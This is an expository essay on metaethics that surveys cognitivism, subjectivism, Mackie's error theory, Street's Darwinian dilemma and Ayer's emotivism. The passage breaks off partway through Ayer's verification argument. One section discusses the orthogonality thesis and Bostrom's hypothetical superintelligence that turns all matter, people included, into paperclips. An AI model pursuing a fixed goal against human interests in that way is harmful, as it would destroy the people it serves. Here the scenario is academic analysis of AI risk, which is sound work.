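# Whether recognising value is a form of cognition, and whether intelligence needs values to reason well

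## Two questions about value and reasoning

A value judgement is a judgement that something is good or bad, better or worse, right or wrong, or worth caring about. Examples are that an act was cruel, that a proof is elegant, and that a life is worth living. In metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what such judgements are, philosophers disagree about whether value judgements recognise something, as sight and inference do, or only express how the judge feels. Philosophers also disagree about whether good reasoning requires values. Some think an agent could reason superbly while pursuing something pointless or monstrous. Others think that good reasoning already depends on values, and that a more intelligent agent would tend to have better ones. Researchers who worry about advanced AI have taken up this second dispute because they want to know whether a very intelligent machine could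 have bad aims.

Suppose that at a family dinner a man tells his brother, who has just failed his law exams for the third time, that at least their mother isn't alive to see it. Ruth, a guest, judges the remark cruel. Four things are going on here. Ruth believes that the remark was cruel. She feels something, perhaps a wince or anger on the brother's behalf. She is either right or wrong about the remark. And she may or may not be moved to do something, such as change the subject.

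Any of these can occur without the others, though they usually occur together and are easy to mistake for a single event. A guest who is tired after a double shift may believe that the remark was cruel and feel nothing. Another, who has disliked the speaker for years, may wince at the remark while knowing it was harmless. Ruth may have both the belief and the feeling and still be mistaken. Perhaps the brother made the same joke about himself an hour earlier, and the two men have talked about their mother like this since she died. A guest who enjoys seeing people humiliated may recognise exactly how cruel the remark was and hope to hear another.

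### Four tests for a cognitive faculty

Asking whether Ruth recognised something means asking whether her judgement came from a cognitive faculty, which requires a standard for what counts as cognitive. The description of belief in Hills's *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement* (2015) supplies one. A belief represents the world as being a certain way, and people typically form beliefs in response to evidence and then use them in reasoning and action. Philosophers add that beliefs have a mind-to-world "direction of fit", while desires and similar attitudes have the opposite one. If there is no milk in the fridge, Ruth's belief that there is some is at fault and she should change it, but nothing is wrong with her wanting milk there, and she can go to the shop. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism* uses this contrast to distinguish cognitive from non-cognitive states.

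Four tests follow from this picture:

1. A cognitive faculty represents something as being so. Sight represents the kettle as boiling. A craving for salt, on the usual view, represents nothing as being the case.
2. It can err. There is a difference between how it represents things and how they are.
3. It responds to evidence. New information that counts against what it represents tends to change the verdict, and ought to.
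4. It can yield knowledge. In favourable conditions the person ends up knowing something, and has not merely guessed well.

Ruth's judgement seems to pass. It represents the remark as cruel, it could be mistaken, and she would probably withdraw it if she learned about the brothers' running joke. But changing in response to new information isn't enough to pass the evidence test, because desires do that too. A walker who wants to eat a mushroom stops wanting to when a friend identifies it as a death cap, and nobody concludes that the want was a belief. The new information about the dinner also has to bear on whether Ruth's verdict was true, and whether value judgements can be true is part of what the two sides dispute.

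Hills raises a subtler difficulty about testimony. If someone says that a one per cent rise in sales tax would bring in a certain number of millions, a sensible listener checks that she knows about tax and then takes her word for it. But if she says that raising sales tax is morally wrong, many philosophers, including Hills, think the listener should ask for reasons and make up his own mind, even if she is reliable. This is puzzling if moral judgements are beliefs, because beliefs ought to respond to good evidence, and reliable testimony is ordinarily good evidence. Hills responds by distinguishing a broad sense of belief, which requires only that the state represent the world, from a narrow sense, in which the state also aims at knowledge. Moral judgements might be beliefs in the broad sense while aiming at understanding why something is wrong. They would then pass the tests of representation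 and error but still stand in an unusual relation to evidence and knowledge. Some philosophers reject this view of moral testimony and think people can and should acquire moral knowledge on trust. The difficulty also looks milder for "cruel" than for "wrong", since most people would take a trusted friend's word that somebody was cruel at a party they missed.

### The main positions

Most of the literature concerns moral judgements, but its labels also apply to value judgements in general. Cognitivism is the view that value judgements are beliefs, which can be true or false. Hills notes that philosophers define the rival view, non-cognitivism, either negatively, as the denial that these judgements are beliefs, or positively, as the claim that they are desire-like states such as emotions, intentions or commitments. Its early form, emotivism, holds that value judgements express feelings and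 invite others to share them. A. J. Ayer gave the best-known example in 1936. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism*, Ayer thought that someone who calls stealing money wrong states nothing true or false. It is as if the speaker had said "Stealing money!!" in a tone of special disapproval, which doesn't use the word "wrong" and so raises no question about whether wrongness exists.

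Error theory is easy to confuse with non-cognitivism. Both hold that there are no moral properties or facts, but they differ, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* explains, over what people are doing when they talk as if there were. Non-cognitivists think that a person who condemns theft isn't trying to describe anything, while error theorists think the person is trying to and failing. The standard comparison is with atheists, who usually think that a believer who says "God loves you" is expressing a sincere belief, but a false one because there is no God. Error theorists about value likewise hold that value judgements are beliefs and that none of them is true, because there are no objective values.

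The remaining two positions allow that some value judgements are true. Value subjectivism is the view that whether something is valuable depends on the attitudes of some person or group. Value realism is the view that some value judgements are true independently of anyone's attitudes.

| Position | Is the judgement a belief? | Is it ever true? | Does its truth depend on attitudes? |
|---|---|---|---|
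| Non-cognitivism | No | No, or not as beliefs are | Does not arise |
| Error theory | Yes | No | Does not arise |
| Subjectivism (standard form) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Realism | Yes | Yes | No |

A subjectivist can be a cognitivist, because reporting an attitude differs from expressing one. "I disapprove of that remark" reports an attitude and is true or false, whereas a groan expresses the attitude and is neither. A subjectivist who thinks somebody's attitudes make "that was cruel" true or false is treating that judgement as a belief.

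The entry on anti-realism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a diamond to illustrate this kind of dependence. The diamond is made of carbon whatever anyone thinks, but it is worth $1,000 only because people value it as they do. Yet a jeweller can misprice a diamond, look up recent sales, correct the figure and then know what it is worth. A subjectivist's value judgements could pass all four tests in the same way. How much room they leave for error depends on whose attitudes count. If Ruth's own attitudes settle whether the remark was cruel, she can be wrong only about herself, but if a whole community's attitudes settle it, she can be wrong much as the jeweller can. Hills adds that the version based on each person's own attitudes has a drawback, since it makes moral truth relative to each person.

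Realists accept that whether the remark was cruel depends on states of mind, such as what the speaker intended and whether his brother was hurt. If they didn't, realism would be trivially false, because the moral standing of an act nearly always depends on somebody's intentions, pleasures or pains. But realists deny that anyone's disapproval makes the remark bad. Relativism is a separate issue, because a view can be both relativist and realist. For example, a relativist might hold that different duties bind members of different castes and that this is simply how the universe is.

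Realism does not guarantee moral knowledge either. If knowledge is justified true belief, one can deny moral knowledge by denying that moral judgements are beliefs, as non-cognitivists do, that they are ever true, as error theorists do, or that they are ever justified. A realist can hold that they are never justified. If moral facts hold whatever anyone thinks, everyone might get them wrong. The claim that there are objective values is therefore separate from the claim that people have a faculty for recognising values, and a subjectivist may accept the second while rejecting the first.

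### Judgement and motivation

Motivational internalism is the view that sincerely judging an act right necessarily brings some motivation to do it. If Ruth sincerely concludes that she ought to speak up, internalists hold that she must have some motivation to do so. Externalists deny this and hold that the motivation comes from something other than the judgement, such as a wish to do what is right, which most people have and a few may lack.

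Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* describes the amoralist, the figure the two sides usually argue about, who gives sound ethical advice and perhaps even writes excellent papers in moral philosophy, but feels no inclination to act on any of it. Externalists accept the amoralist's moral judgements as genuine. Strong internalists deny this, arguing that the amoralist either lacks the relevant concepts or uses "ought" only to mean what other people call obligatory. Many internalists hold a weaker view, for instance that moral judgements necessarily motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, or that other motives can override this motivation.

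Internalism bears on both disputes. If moral judgements always motivate and beliefs alone never do, then moral judgements are not beliefs. Hills thinks this may be the most discussed argument in metaethics, but is not persuaded by it. If knowing what is right always brings some motive to do it, then an agent clever enough to find out what is right would have at least some motive to be good.

David Bourget and David Chalmers ran the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers. Dung reports that 65.35% of the specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 25.88% towards anti-realism. On motivation they were split, with 41.18% for internalism and 44.80% for externalism. The profession as a whole looks similar. PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, which cover 1,785 respondents, report 62.07% for realism and 26.12% for anti-realism, 41.01% for internalism and 39.33% for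 externalism, and 69.25% for cognitivism and 20.72% for non-cognitivism.

These numbers concern morality, and philosophers do not treat all values alike. On aesthetic value, which is closer to the case of the elegant proof, 43.53% of respondents chose "objective" and 40.59% chose "subjective". The separate percentages for realism and internalism also don't show how many metaethicists hold both views. If the two views were independent, about 27% would hold both, but Dung thinks it clear that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the true share is probably lower.

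### What reasoning might need

Whether an agent could reason well without values is several questions, because "values" can mean several things. A poisoner, for example, could plan a murder well enough that no coroner would detect it.

He needs standards of good thinking. He has to trust a toxicology textbook over a rumour, give up a theory about dosage when the figures contradict it, and notice when two parts of the plan conflict. Philosophers call such standards for belief and inquiry, including proportioning belief to evidence, epistemic norms. They are evaluative in the sense that anyone who applies them treats some beliefs and inferences as better than others. It is hard to see how anything could reason well while violating all of them. It is less clear that a reasoner has to value them, since a pocket calculator conforms to the rules of arithmetic without caring about them.

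A poisoner needs some sense of what is worth thinking about. If he investigated every fact about his victim's house, from the number of bricks in the chimney to the age of the doormat, he would never get to the poisoning. He has to pick out the few facts that matter. Perhaps his goal is enough for this, and a question matters to him exactly as far as its answer would help him kill. Or perhaps good inquiry requires a sense of what is important that no explicitly stated goal would supply.

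It is not obvious that he needs morally good ends. Someone might answer that his reasoning fails here, because he has overlooked an excellent reason to stop, which is that his victim would die. Whether this is a failure of reasoning, or some other failure in a man who reasons perfectly well, depends on whether reason can assess an agent's ultimate ends.

These needs are independent enough that an argument for one may not support another. Even if every reasoner must respect evidence, it does not follow that every reasoner must be kind. An argument that moves from epistemic norms to moral goodness because both are called "values" leaves out the hard part, which is showing that one leads to the other.

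### Intelligence and final ends

A final end is something an agent pursues for its own sake. If the poisoner wants the murder only for the inheritance, the murder has instrumental value for him, which is value as a means to a further end. Two notions of intelligence correspond to this distinction. Instrumental intelligence is skill at finding means to whatever ends an agent has. General intelligence is cognitive ability across virtually all domains, and it may include the ability to reflect on whether ends are worth having.

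The difference matters for the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom put forward in 2012. The thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final end. The usual example is a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than human beings, whose only final end is to maximise the number of paperclips in the universe. It turns all available matter, including people, into paperclips. Dung observes that the thesis presupposes the instrumental notion of intelligence. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon use the broader notion. They argue that since human beings can reconsider whether their goals are sensible, a machine that surpassed them in every domain should be able to do so too.

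The thesis also has a weak and a strong form. The weak form is that highly intelligent agents with more or less any final end could exist, and Bostrom's wording commits him only to this. The strong form adds that agents with bizarre or terrible ends are no harder to build than equally intelligent agents with good ones. Evidence can count against the strong form without counting against the weak one. The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethically relevant features of a situation may have a common basis, so that systems with high general intelligence would tend to acquire moral abilities too. Dung grants that this is compatible with the thesis as Bostrom words it. But if the suggestion also held for a system's ends, a superintelligence would very likely have good ones, and the argument that such a machine endangers humanity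 would be much weaker.

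## Value subjectivism and the arguments against objective value

### Hume's search for the vice

The classic argument for locating value in the person judging comes from David Hume. In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, the opening section of Book 3 of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), Hume asks the reader to take any act that everyone agrees is vicious, such as a wilful murder, and look for the fact about it that we call vice. The reader will find motives, passions, intentions and thoughts, but the vice "entirely escapes you, as long as you consider the object". The reader finds it only by looking inward, as a feeling of disapproval towards the murder, and the existence of that feeling is a fact about the reader.

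Hume argues by elimination. He thinks reason only compares ideas, as in geometry, and infers matters of fact, so if reason discovered vice, vice would have to be either a relation or a matter of fact. The murder passage argues against the second option. Against the first, Hume describes an oak that drops a seed, which grows into a sapling that overtops and kills the oak. The sapling has the same relation to the oak as a parricide has to his father, since it destroyed what gave it life, yet nobody blames the sapling. An obvious answer is that the parricide chose to kill. Hume replies that a choice is only a different cause of the same relations. This is hard to accept, because the parricide knows who his victim is and means him to die, and no sapling stands in those relations to anything.

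Hume's search for the vice in a murder is less conclusive than he supposed. An accountant who searched a bankrupt firm's premises would find desks and invoices but no further item that was its insolvency, yet the firm is insolvent because it cannot pay its debts. A realist can likewise say that the vice of the murder consists in things on Hume's list, such as the intention to kill an innocent person for money. Hume would ask why that amounts to vice. At the end of the section, he complains that writers on morals move from what is the case to what ought to be without explaining how one could follow from the other. Being unable to pay its debts makes a firm insolvent because that is what "insolvent" means. The meaning of "wrong" is much less obviously tied to facts about intentions, so a realist has to explain the connection.

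Hume also argues that moral distinctions do not come from reason, because morality moves people to act and reason alone never does. Externalists about motivation can reply that morality moves only people who already care about it.

Hume gives a reason to doubt that recognising value passes the first of the four tests for a cognitive faculty, which is that the faculty represents something as being so. He holds that passions represent nothing and so cannot be true or false. If Ruth's verdict on the remark at dinner is only a wince, it fails this test, as a craving for salt does. But Hume also writes that a person who calls an act vicious means only that contemplating it gives them a feeling of blame, and a statement about one's own feelings can be true or false. He compares vice to colours and sounds, which the philosophers of his time took to be perceptions in the mind. This comparison leaves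 room for cognitivism, because judgements of colour can be wrong even if colour depends on perceivers. A man who buys a suit that looks black under yellow shop lights may find outdoors that it is navy. Among Hume's successors, emotivists took up the first idea and held that a verdict expresses a feeling, while subjectivists took up the second and held that it reports one.

### Approval under ideal conditions

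In its simplest form, subjectivism is the view that "X is good" means "I approve of X". Philosophers usually raise two objections to it.

One objection to simple subjectivism concerns disagreement. Suppose Ruth says that it was wrong to bring up the mother, and the speaker's wife says that it wasn't. On this view, Ruth has said that she disapproves and the wife has said that she doesn't. Both statements are true, and each woman could accept the other's, as they could if one had said she was cold and the other that she was warm. But they plainly disagree. The subjectivist can answer that their attitudes clash, but must then concede that their statements don't. An emotivist can give the same answer without treating moral statements as reports of attitudes.

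The other objection is that simple subjectivism makes sincere judges almost infallible. If Ruth later learns about the brothers' running joke, she will say she was wrong about the remark. Simple subjectivism implies that she was right, because she did disapprove at the time, and that she has only changed her attitude since. She could be wrong only if she misread her own feelings. The view therefore fails the test of error almost completely. It also distorts the test of evidence, because what she learned about the brothers would have no bearing on whether her original verdict was true.

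Replacing "I" with "my community" leaves more room for individual error, but it also means that the first person in a town to object to foot-binding is mistaken simply because everyone else approves of it.

Subjectivists usually repair the theory by appealing to what people would value in better conditions than their actual ones. In *Dispositional theories of value* (first published in 1989), David Lewis proposes that a thing is valuable exactly when we would tend to value it under ideal conditions. He notes that this leaves open, among other things, what valuing is, which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. He answers the first two by saying that to value something is to desire to desire it, and that the ideal condition is the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. An addict who craves a drug but wishes he didn't therefore desires the drug without valuing it. A man who thinks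 he would value living alone on an island may find that he wouldn't once he imagines the winters properly.

This version answers both objections. Ruth can now be mistaken about what she would value if she knew and imagined more, and learning about the joke helps her correct the mistake. She and the speaker's wife can also disagree, provided "we" covers both of them. Value judgements would then pass all four tests, though value would still depend on attitudes.

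The proposal leaves at least two things unexplained. One is what makes the ideal conditions ideal. If they are whatever conditions allow people to recognise what is valuable, the definition is circular. If they are a list, such as full information and vivid imagination, its defenders have to explain why responses in those conditions have authority. A man who vividly imagined everything that happens in an abattoir might never want meat again, but it is unclear whether he would have learned something about value or only lost his appetite for meat.

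The second is what to say if people would not all respond alike. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, calls this a recurring problem for dispositional theories. Some people might value a life of military glory and others a quiet one, however well they imagined both. Lewis thought that a speaker starts by claiming that all mankind is disposed to value the thing, retreats to weaker claims when challenged, and in the last resort speaks only for himself. The first objection to simple subjectivism then returns. Another option is to hold that values require agreement, and that without enough of it there are no values. Smith (1989), who offered a dispositional theory of rightness at the same symposium, allowed that such a theory could be combined with error theory. Lewis granted that perhaps nothing fully deserves the name of value, though what we are disposed to value may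 deserve it well enough for ordinary purposes.

### Mackie's claim and the argument from relativity

J. L. Mackie opens *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) with the sentence "There are no objective values." He calls his position subjectivism, but it is a claim about what exists, not the claim that "this is right" means "I approve of this". As Berker (2019) explains in *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist*, Mackie thinks that the claim about meaning entails his own, but not the reverse. Someone can deny that objective values exist and still believe, as Mackie does, that ordinary speakers are trying to describe them.

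Most philosophers read Mackie as an error theorist, but Berker disagrees. He counts forty-six places where Mackie says there are no objective values and fourteen where he says there are no objective moral values, but none where he says there are no moral values. Berker concludes that Mackie thought people invent moral values, and that only the implicit claim to objectivity in ordinary moral judgement is false. Lossau, in *Mackie and the Meaning of Moral Terms*, also finds no place in Mackie's book where he endorses without qualification the view that moral statements are never true. The dispute affects how value judgements fare on the four tests, because invented values would still give people something to be right or wrong about. It makes little difference to Mackie's two main arguments, which are both against objective values.

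A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019) sets out the first of them, the argument from relativity, in three steps. With the comparison of explanations made explicit, it runs as follows:

1. Moral codes differ greatly from one society, period and class to another.
2. The best explanation of these differences is that people's moral views reflect their different ways of life. It is less plausible that they are all perceiving objective values, and that most of them are perceiving badly.
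3. So there is good reason to believe that there are no objective values.

Disagreement alone would not establish much, because historians and biologists disagree too. But Mackie thinks they disagree because they draw speculative inferences from thin evidence, and that moral disagreement has a different source. His example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Moral Anti-Realism* presents it, is two cultures that disagree about monogamy. One culture might have access to moral facts about marriage that the other lacks, but it seems likelier that monogamy developed in only one of them, for ordinary historical reasons, and that people there came to approve of it because they lived that way.

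Some realists deny the first premise and say that the disagreement is less fundamental than it looks, because the same principle can require different things in different circumstances. If a war has killed a third of the young men, a society that wants everybody to have a family may have a reason to allow polygamy that its neighbours lack. Mackie anticipates this reply and answers that people mostly do not reach their verdicts by applying a shared general principle to local conditions. He thinks that something in the act arouses an immediate response in them, and would arouse a very different one in others.

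Realists can also accept that people disagree about morals and attribute the disagreement to error. People have more at stake in morals than in chemistry. A planter whose fortune consisted of slaves, for example, had a strong motive to find slavery acceptable. Such motives explain why moral error might be common and persistent even if there were moral facts. But realists then need a way to identify who is in error without assuming that their own moral views are correct.

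Premise 2 is convincing about marriage customs but seems much less so about the Quakers who freed their slaves in the eighteenth century, since they turned against the way of life they had been leading, and did so after much argument. The argument from relativity mainly threatens the claim that moral verdicts pass the test of evidence. If custom produces these verdicts and they would be the same whatever the evidence, they do not come from a cognitive faculty and could amount to knowledge only by luck. The argument gives no reason to doubt that the verdicts represent acts as right or wrong.

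### The argument from queerness

Mackie's second argument is that objective values would be too strange to believe in. Harvard University's *Mackie's Argument from Queerness for Nihilism* (2018), a set of lecture notes, compares it with an argument against phlogiston, the substance that early chemists thought burning bodies gave off. If phlogiston existed, every flammable body would store it and release it in burning. Nothing answers to that description, so there is no phlogiston. The argument about values has the same form:

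1. If there were objective values, they would be objectively prescriptive.
2. Nothing is objectively prescriptive.
3. So there are no objective values.

On the usual reading, Mackie adds that moral values would have to be objective to exist at all, and concludes that there are none.

An objectively prescriptive fact would, by its own nature, require people to act in a certain way, whatever they wanted. Mackie's model is Plato's Form of the Good. Anyone who knew the Form would thereby know what to pursue and have an overriding motive to pursue it. Philosophers disagree about whether Mackie means that such a fact would necessarily motivate everyone who recognised it or necessarily give them a reason to act.

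Mackie supports the second premise on partly metaphysical and partly epistemological grounds. Values of this kind would be "utterly different from anything else in the universe", and people could know about them only through a special faculty unlike their ordinary ways of knowing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the epistemological argument depends on the metaphysical one, because people would need a peculiar faculty only if the properties were peculiar. Mackie also asks how value attaches to ordinary facts. Ruth may say that the remark was wrong because it was deliberately cruel. The cruelty consists of what the speaker intended and how his brother felt, but Mackie asks what in the world "because" refers to.

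Strangeness alone is a weak objection to objective values. Physicists believe in particles with no definite position because they have experimental evidence for them. Mackie must also show that we have no comparable reason to believe in objective values. He argues for this by explaining how people might have come to believe in them even if none existed, for instance by projecting their attitudes onto the things that arouse them.

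Naturalist realists reject the first premise. They hold that value is a natural property that ordinary observation can discover, and that it need not contain a built-in demand. Richard Boyd argued in 1988 that goodness is a cluster of things that meet human needs and tend to sustain one another, such as friendship, health and some control over one's life. On his view, the word "good" refers to this cluster because the cluster has regulated how people use the word over a long time. People can therefore talk about goodness without knowing its nature, just as they talked about water for thousands of years before anyone knew that it was H₂O. Peter Railton identifies a person's own good with what that person would want themselves to want if they were fully informed. On either account, value is not a strange kind of property, and people need no special faculty to detect it.

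The drawback is that a person could know all about Boyd's cluster and not care. Mackie would say that when people call something wrong, they mean that there is a demand on them whether they care or not, and that this account leaves that out. Externalists have no reason to grant Mackie's first premise if it concerns motives, but it is harder to avoid if it concerns reasons. Many people think that an amoralist could be unmoved by a child's pain and still have a reason to stop causing it.

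Other realists accept that values make demands on us and look for a faculty that could detect those demands. Some of them find it in the emotions. Unless one of these replies succeeds, the argument threatens the claim that value judgements pass the test of knowledge. Its metaphysical half implies that there is nothing for them to be right about, and its epistemological half implies that we couldn't find out if there were. But value judgements would still pass the first test, because they represent the world as containing demands, even if the argument is right that it contains none.

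### Street's evolutionary dilemma

Mackie explains moral belief mostly through customs, while Sharon Street offers an explanation that goes back further. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), she argues against value realism, the view that value does not depend on our attitudes. She counts desires and unreflective leanings among these attitudes, as well as considered judgements.

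She starts from the claim that natural selection has enormously influenced what people value. Almost everywhere, people think that they have reason to do what will keep them alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should repay kindness with kindness. They could in principle have thought the reverse, but a creature that took danger as a reason to approach and kinship as a reason to attack would leave few descendants. Chimpanzees seem somewhat inclined to help those who have groomed them or shared food with them, which suggests that the human judgements have older evolutionary origins.

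Street thinks that our ancestors inherited crude tendencies to feel that certain responses were called for, rather than judgements such as "you ought to help those who help you". These tendencies later influenced the judgements people made once they could talk and reflect. If humans had evolved more like lions, whose males often kill cubs that aren't their own, our considered views on infanticide would presumably be different. She admits that the evolutionary story is speculative and presents her conclusion as conditional on its being roughly right.

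The realist now has to explain how selection relates to the independent truths about value. If there is no relation, most of our value judgements are probably false. Trusting them would be like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. It could end up in so many other places that reaching Bermuda would be an extraordinary coincidence.

A natural reply is that people can correct evolution's influence on their values through reflection, which over thousands of years has led them to give up many values that evolution probably favoured. Street agrees that reflection has changed people's values a great deal, but denies that it can remove the distortion. A person has to rely on some value judgements to assess others, so if selection has distorted all of them, the judgements used to make corrections are distorted too. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer think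 that some value judgements escape this problem. Selection would favour concern for one's relatives and allies, they argue, but not the principle that everyone's good matters equally, so reason better explains why people accept that principle. Street could answer that people might reach it by starting from an evolved concern for a few individuals and then demanding consistency. The demand for consistency may well be sound, but it would have led creatures who started with different concerns to different principles, and it cannot establish which starting point was correct.

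Suppose instead that natural selection's influence on our value judgements is related to truths about value. The realist will want to say that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise these truths, much as it favoured ancestors who could recognise predators. Street calls this the tracking account. She points out that it is a scientific hypothesis and compares it with a rival, the adaptive link account, on which the judgement that one should care for one's children spread because people who made it cared for their children and so left more surviving children, regardless of whether the judgement was true.

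Street thinks the adaptive link account is much better than the tracking account. It is simpler, because it does not need independent values. It is also clearer, since noticing a predator has an obvious benefit, but an irreducible truth about value poses no such danger, and it is harder to see why noticing one would help. The adaptive link account also explains more. Human beings have a strong tendency to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group. The adaptive link account predicts this, because insiders were more likely to be relatives or to return a favour. The tracking account predicts it only if outsiders really do deserve worse treatment. The tracking account also cannot explain why people never hold certain values, except by saying that those values are false. One example is the view that something's being purple is a reason to scream at it.

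Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the tracking account and argues that the three main objections to it fail. The two accounts can both be true of the same case. A frog's visual system links a small moving speck to a flick of the tongue, and the link is adaptive because the specks are usually flies, so it works by tracking flies. If facts about value were facts about which ways of living together go well, a creature might benefit from tracking them too. This reply works only if value is a natural property with effects, so it depends on naturalist realism.

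Street argues that naturalists still face the problem, because in practice they use their value judgements to work out which natural facts are facts about value. A philosopher who is sure that Hitler was depraved will look for an account of depravity that applies to him. But selection influenced those judgements too, and it is even harder to see how early humans could have benefited from knowing which natural property goodness is identical to. Railton's account of a person's good avoids this difficulty because the person's own informed desires determine what is good for them. Street does not count the account as realist for the same reason. If Ann were fully informed and no longer wanted a long life, a long life would no longer be part of her good.

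Boyd can say that the history of the word "good", rather than anyone's intuitions, determines what it refers to. Street would reply that creatures who had evolved differently might have a counterpart of "good" that refers to a different property. The two groups would then be talking about different things, and neither would be mistaken. A naturalist who accepts this has good answers to Mackie and Street, but gives up the claim that the other creatures are wrong about what matters.

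Realists may also suggest that our ancestors did not need to track value, because the ability to do so is a byproduct of some other ability. People can do astrophysics, for example, although natural selection never favoured that ability. Street answers that a sophisticated capacity, like the eye, does not arise by accident from something unrelated to it. Astrophysics extends a basic ability to learn about physical objects, and she asks what basic ability the recognition of value extends. If the answer is a basic ability to recognise value, the realist faces the same dilemma about that ability. A realist might say instead that it extends general reasoning. That would explain how people notice inconsistencies in their values, but it is less clear that it would explain how they came to have correct values to reason from.

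Pain is the hardest case for Street, because it seems bad whatever anyone thinks about it and it is easy to explain why animals evolved to feel it. Street asks whether a sensation can be a pain if the creature having it does not mind it. After taking certain drugs, some patients say they have the same sensation as before but it no longer bothers them. If the sensation is still a pain, it is odd to insist that the patient has a reason to get rid of it. If it is a pain only while the patient minds it, its badness depends on an evaluative attitude. Realists can fairly object to this last step. They can agree that pain involves minding a sensation and still hold that it is bad whether or not anyone judges it to be bad, which is the independence many of them care about.

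Value judgements may still pass the first two tests if Street's argument succeeds. They may represent things as good, and on the first side of her dilemma they are wrong most of the time. Her argument threatens the test of knowledge, and with it the idea that consulting our existing values is a way of gathering evidence, but only for values that are independent of attitudes. Street concludes that realism is false, not that nobody knows what is valuable. If value depends on our attitudes, it is no coincidence that our attitudes are a guide to it.

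### The robot and the envelope

In 2022 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith illustrated the realist's difficulty with a robot called Rosie, who lives in a simulation. Her purpose is to make her world as good as possible, with goodness defined by a formula in a sealed envelope outside the simulation. Her maker, Ed, tells her that nobody has ever opened the envelope or knows how its contents came about. He chose her intuitions about the contents by phoning Angela Merkel and asking what reminded her of apple pie. Merkel said helium, so Rosie has always felt that the universe should contain more helium.

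Carlsmith thinks Rosie now has no idea what is in the envelope. Thinking harder won't help her, because making her intuitions more consistent will just make her enthusiasm for helium more consistent. It also wouldn't help if the contents of the envelope could not have been otherwise. The billionth digit of pi could not have been otherwise, but a hunch that it is 9 would still be worthless if Merkel's feelings about pie had produced it.

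This version of the problem applies to non-naturalist realism, which holds that truths about value are not natural facts and cause nothing. If they cause nothing, they played no part in giving people their values. A complete history of someone's upbringing would raise the same problem as an evolutionary explanation, provided that value itself never appeared in it as a cause.

David Enoch (2011) replies that a belief can match a fact without either explaining the other, if a third factor explains both. Selection favours traits that help people survive, and Enoch proposes that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection therefore pushed people to value things that are good, and their beliefs about value are roughly right even though their ancestors never detected any value. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues similarly that Street's dilemma adds nothing to the worries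 realists already have. If pleasure is usually good, then evolution has led people to largely correct values by making them value pleasure. If it is not, people are badly mistaken about value, and a sceptical conclusion is no objection to realism.

Third factors sometimes explain a match. If a witch had thrown a dart at the periodic table, put the name of the element it hit in the envelope and then bewitched Merkel into associating that element with pie, Rosie's intuitions would be excellent evidence. But the witch acted on both the envelope and Merkel, whereas nothing in Enoch's account acts on the facts about value. He just adds that survival is good. Andreas Mogensen objects that this only relocates the coincidence, and Enoch concedes that a small miracle remains. He finds this acceptable because he needs only one coincidence, where there had seemed to be thousands. But Rosie also needs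 only one, that the element in the envelope happens to be the one that reminds Merkel of pie, and she would be rash to count on it.

Realists can answer that everyone is in Rosie's position, since nobody can show that eyesight is reliable without at some point relying on it. Carlsmith grants this, but points out that people who rely on their senses discover how eyes work and why accurate ones were useful, and find nothing to suggest that their sight is accurate by luck. What Rosie discovers about herself does suggest that she would be right only by luck. According to Harvard University's *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a common related reply is that Street's argument would also rule out realism about reasons for belief.

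The most serious comparison is with mathematics. If values are unknowable because they have no effects, then numbers, which also have no effects, should be unknowable too. Yet mathematicians know that there is no largest prime number. Mackie found this reply in the eighteenth-century philosopher Richard Price and took it seriously. He thought the only adequate answer would be to explain how people acquire such knowledge through experience.

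One might argue that arithmetic differs from value because natural selection favoured true beliefs about arithmetic. Someone who saw two lions go behind a rock and only one come out, and who concluded that the rock was now safe, would probably have been killed. Justin Clarke-Doane replied in 2012 that this shows only that our ancestors needed true beliefs about lions, since the second lion would still be behind the rock whether or not numbers exist. If he is right, evolution explains how people track independent numbers no better than it explains how they track independent values.

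Mathematics still differs from value. Mathematicians who accept the same axioms nearly always come to agree about what follows from them, and physics would be hard to do without mathematics. The axioms themselves are more like basic value judgements, since people accept them partly because they seem right. Some philosophers of mathematics deal with this reliance on what seems right by holding that every consistent set of axioms is true of some mathematical objects, so a careful mathematician is unlikely to choose false ones. This strategy helps less with value, because someone deciding how to treat a prisoner would still have to choose between a consistent system of values that favours mercy and one that favours cruelty.

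## Emotivism and reasoning with attitudes

Subjectivists and emotivists both connect value judgements with feelings, but emotivists hold that these judgements express feelings rather than report them. Ayer, in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), points out that someone can express boredom in her tone of voice while talking about something else. An expression of feeling can mislead people without being false, as a faked yawn does.

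Because of this difference, emotivism avoids an objection to simple subjectivism, that it makes sincere judges almost infallible. On the emotivist view, Ruth can't be infallible about whether the remark at dinner was cruel, because there is nothing for her to be right about. But for the same reason, her verdict fails all four tests for a cognitive faculty. It fails the first because it doesn't represent anything as being the case.

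### Ayer's argument from verification

Ayer was a logical positivist. Positivists held that a statement can be true or false only if logic and definitions settle it, as they settle that bachelors are unmarried, or if observation could count for or against it. In outline, Ayer's argument runs as follows:

1. Value judgements are not equivalent to statements that observation could test, such as that most people approve of thrift or that thrift makes people happier.
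2. Logic and definitions do not settle them either.
3. A statement that neither observation nor logic could settle is not true or false.
4. So value judgements are not true or false.

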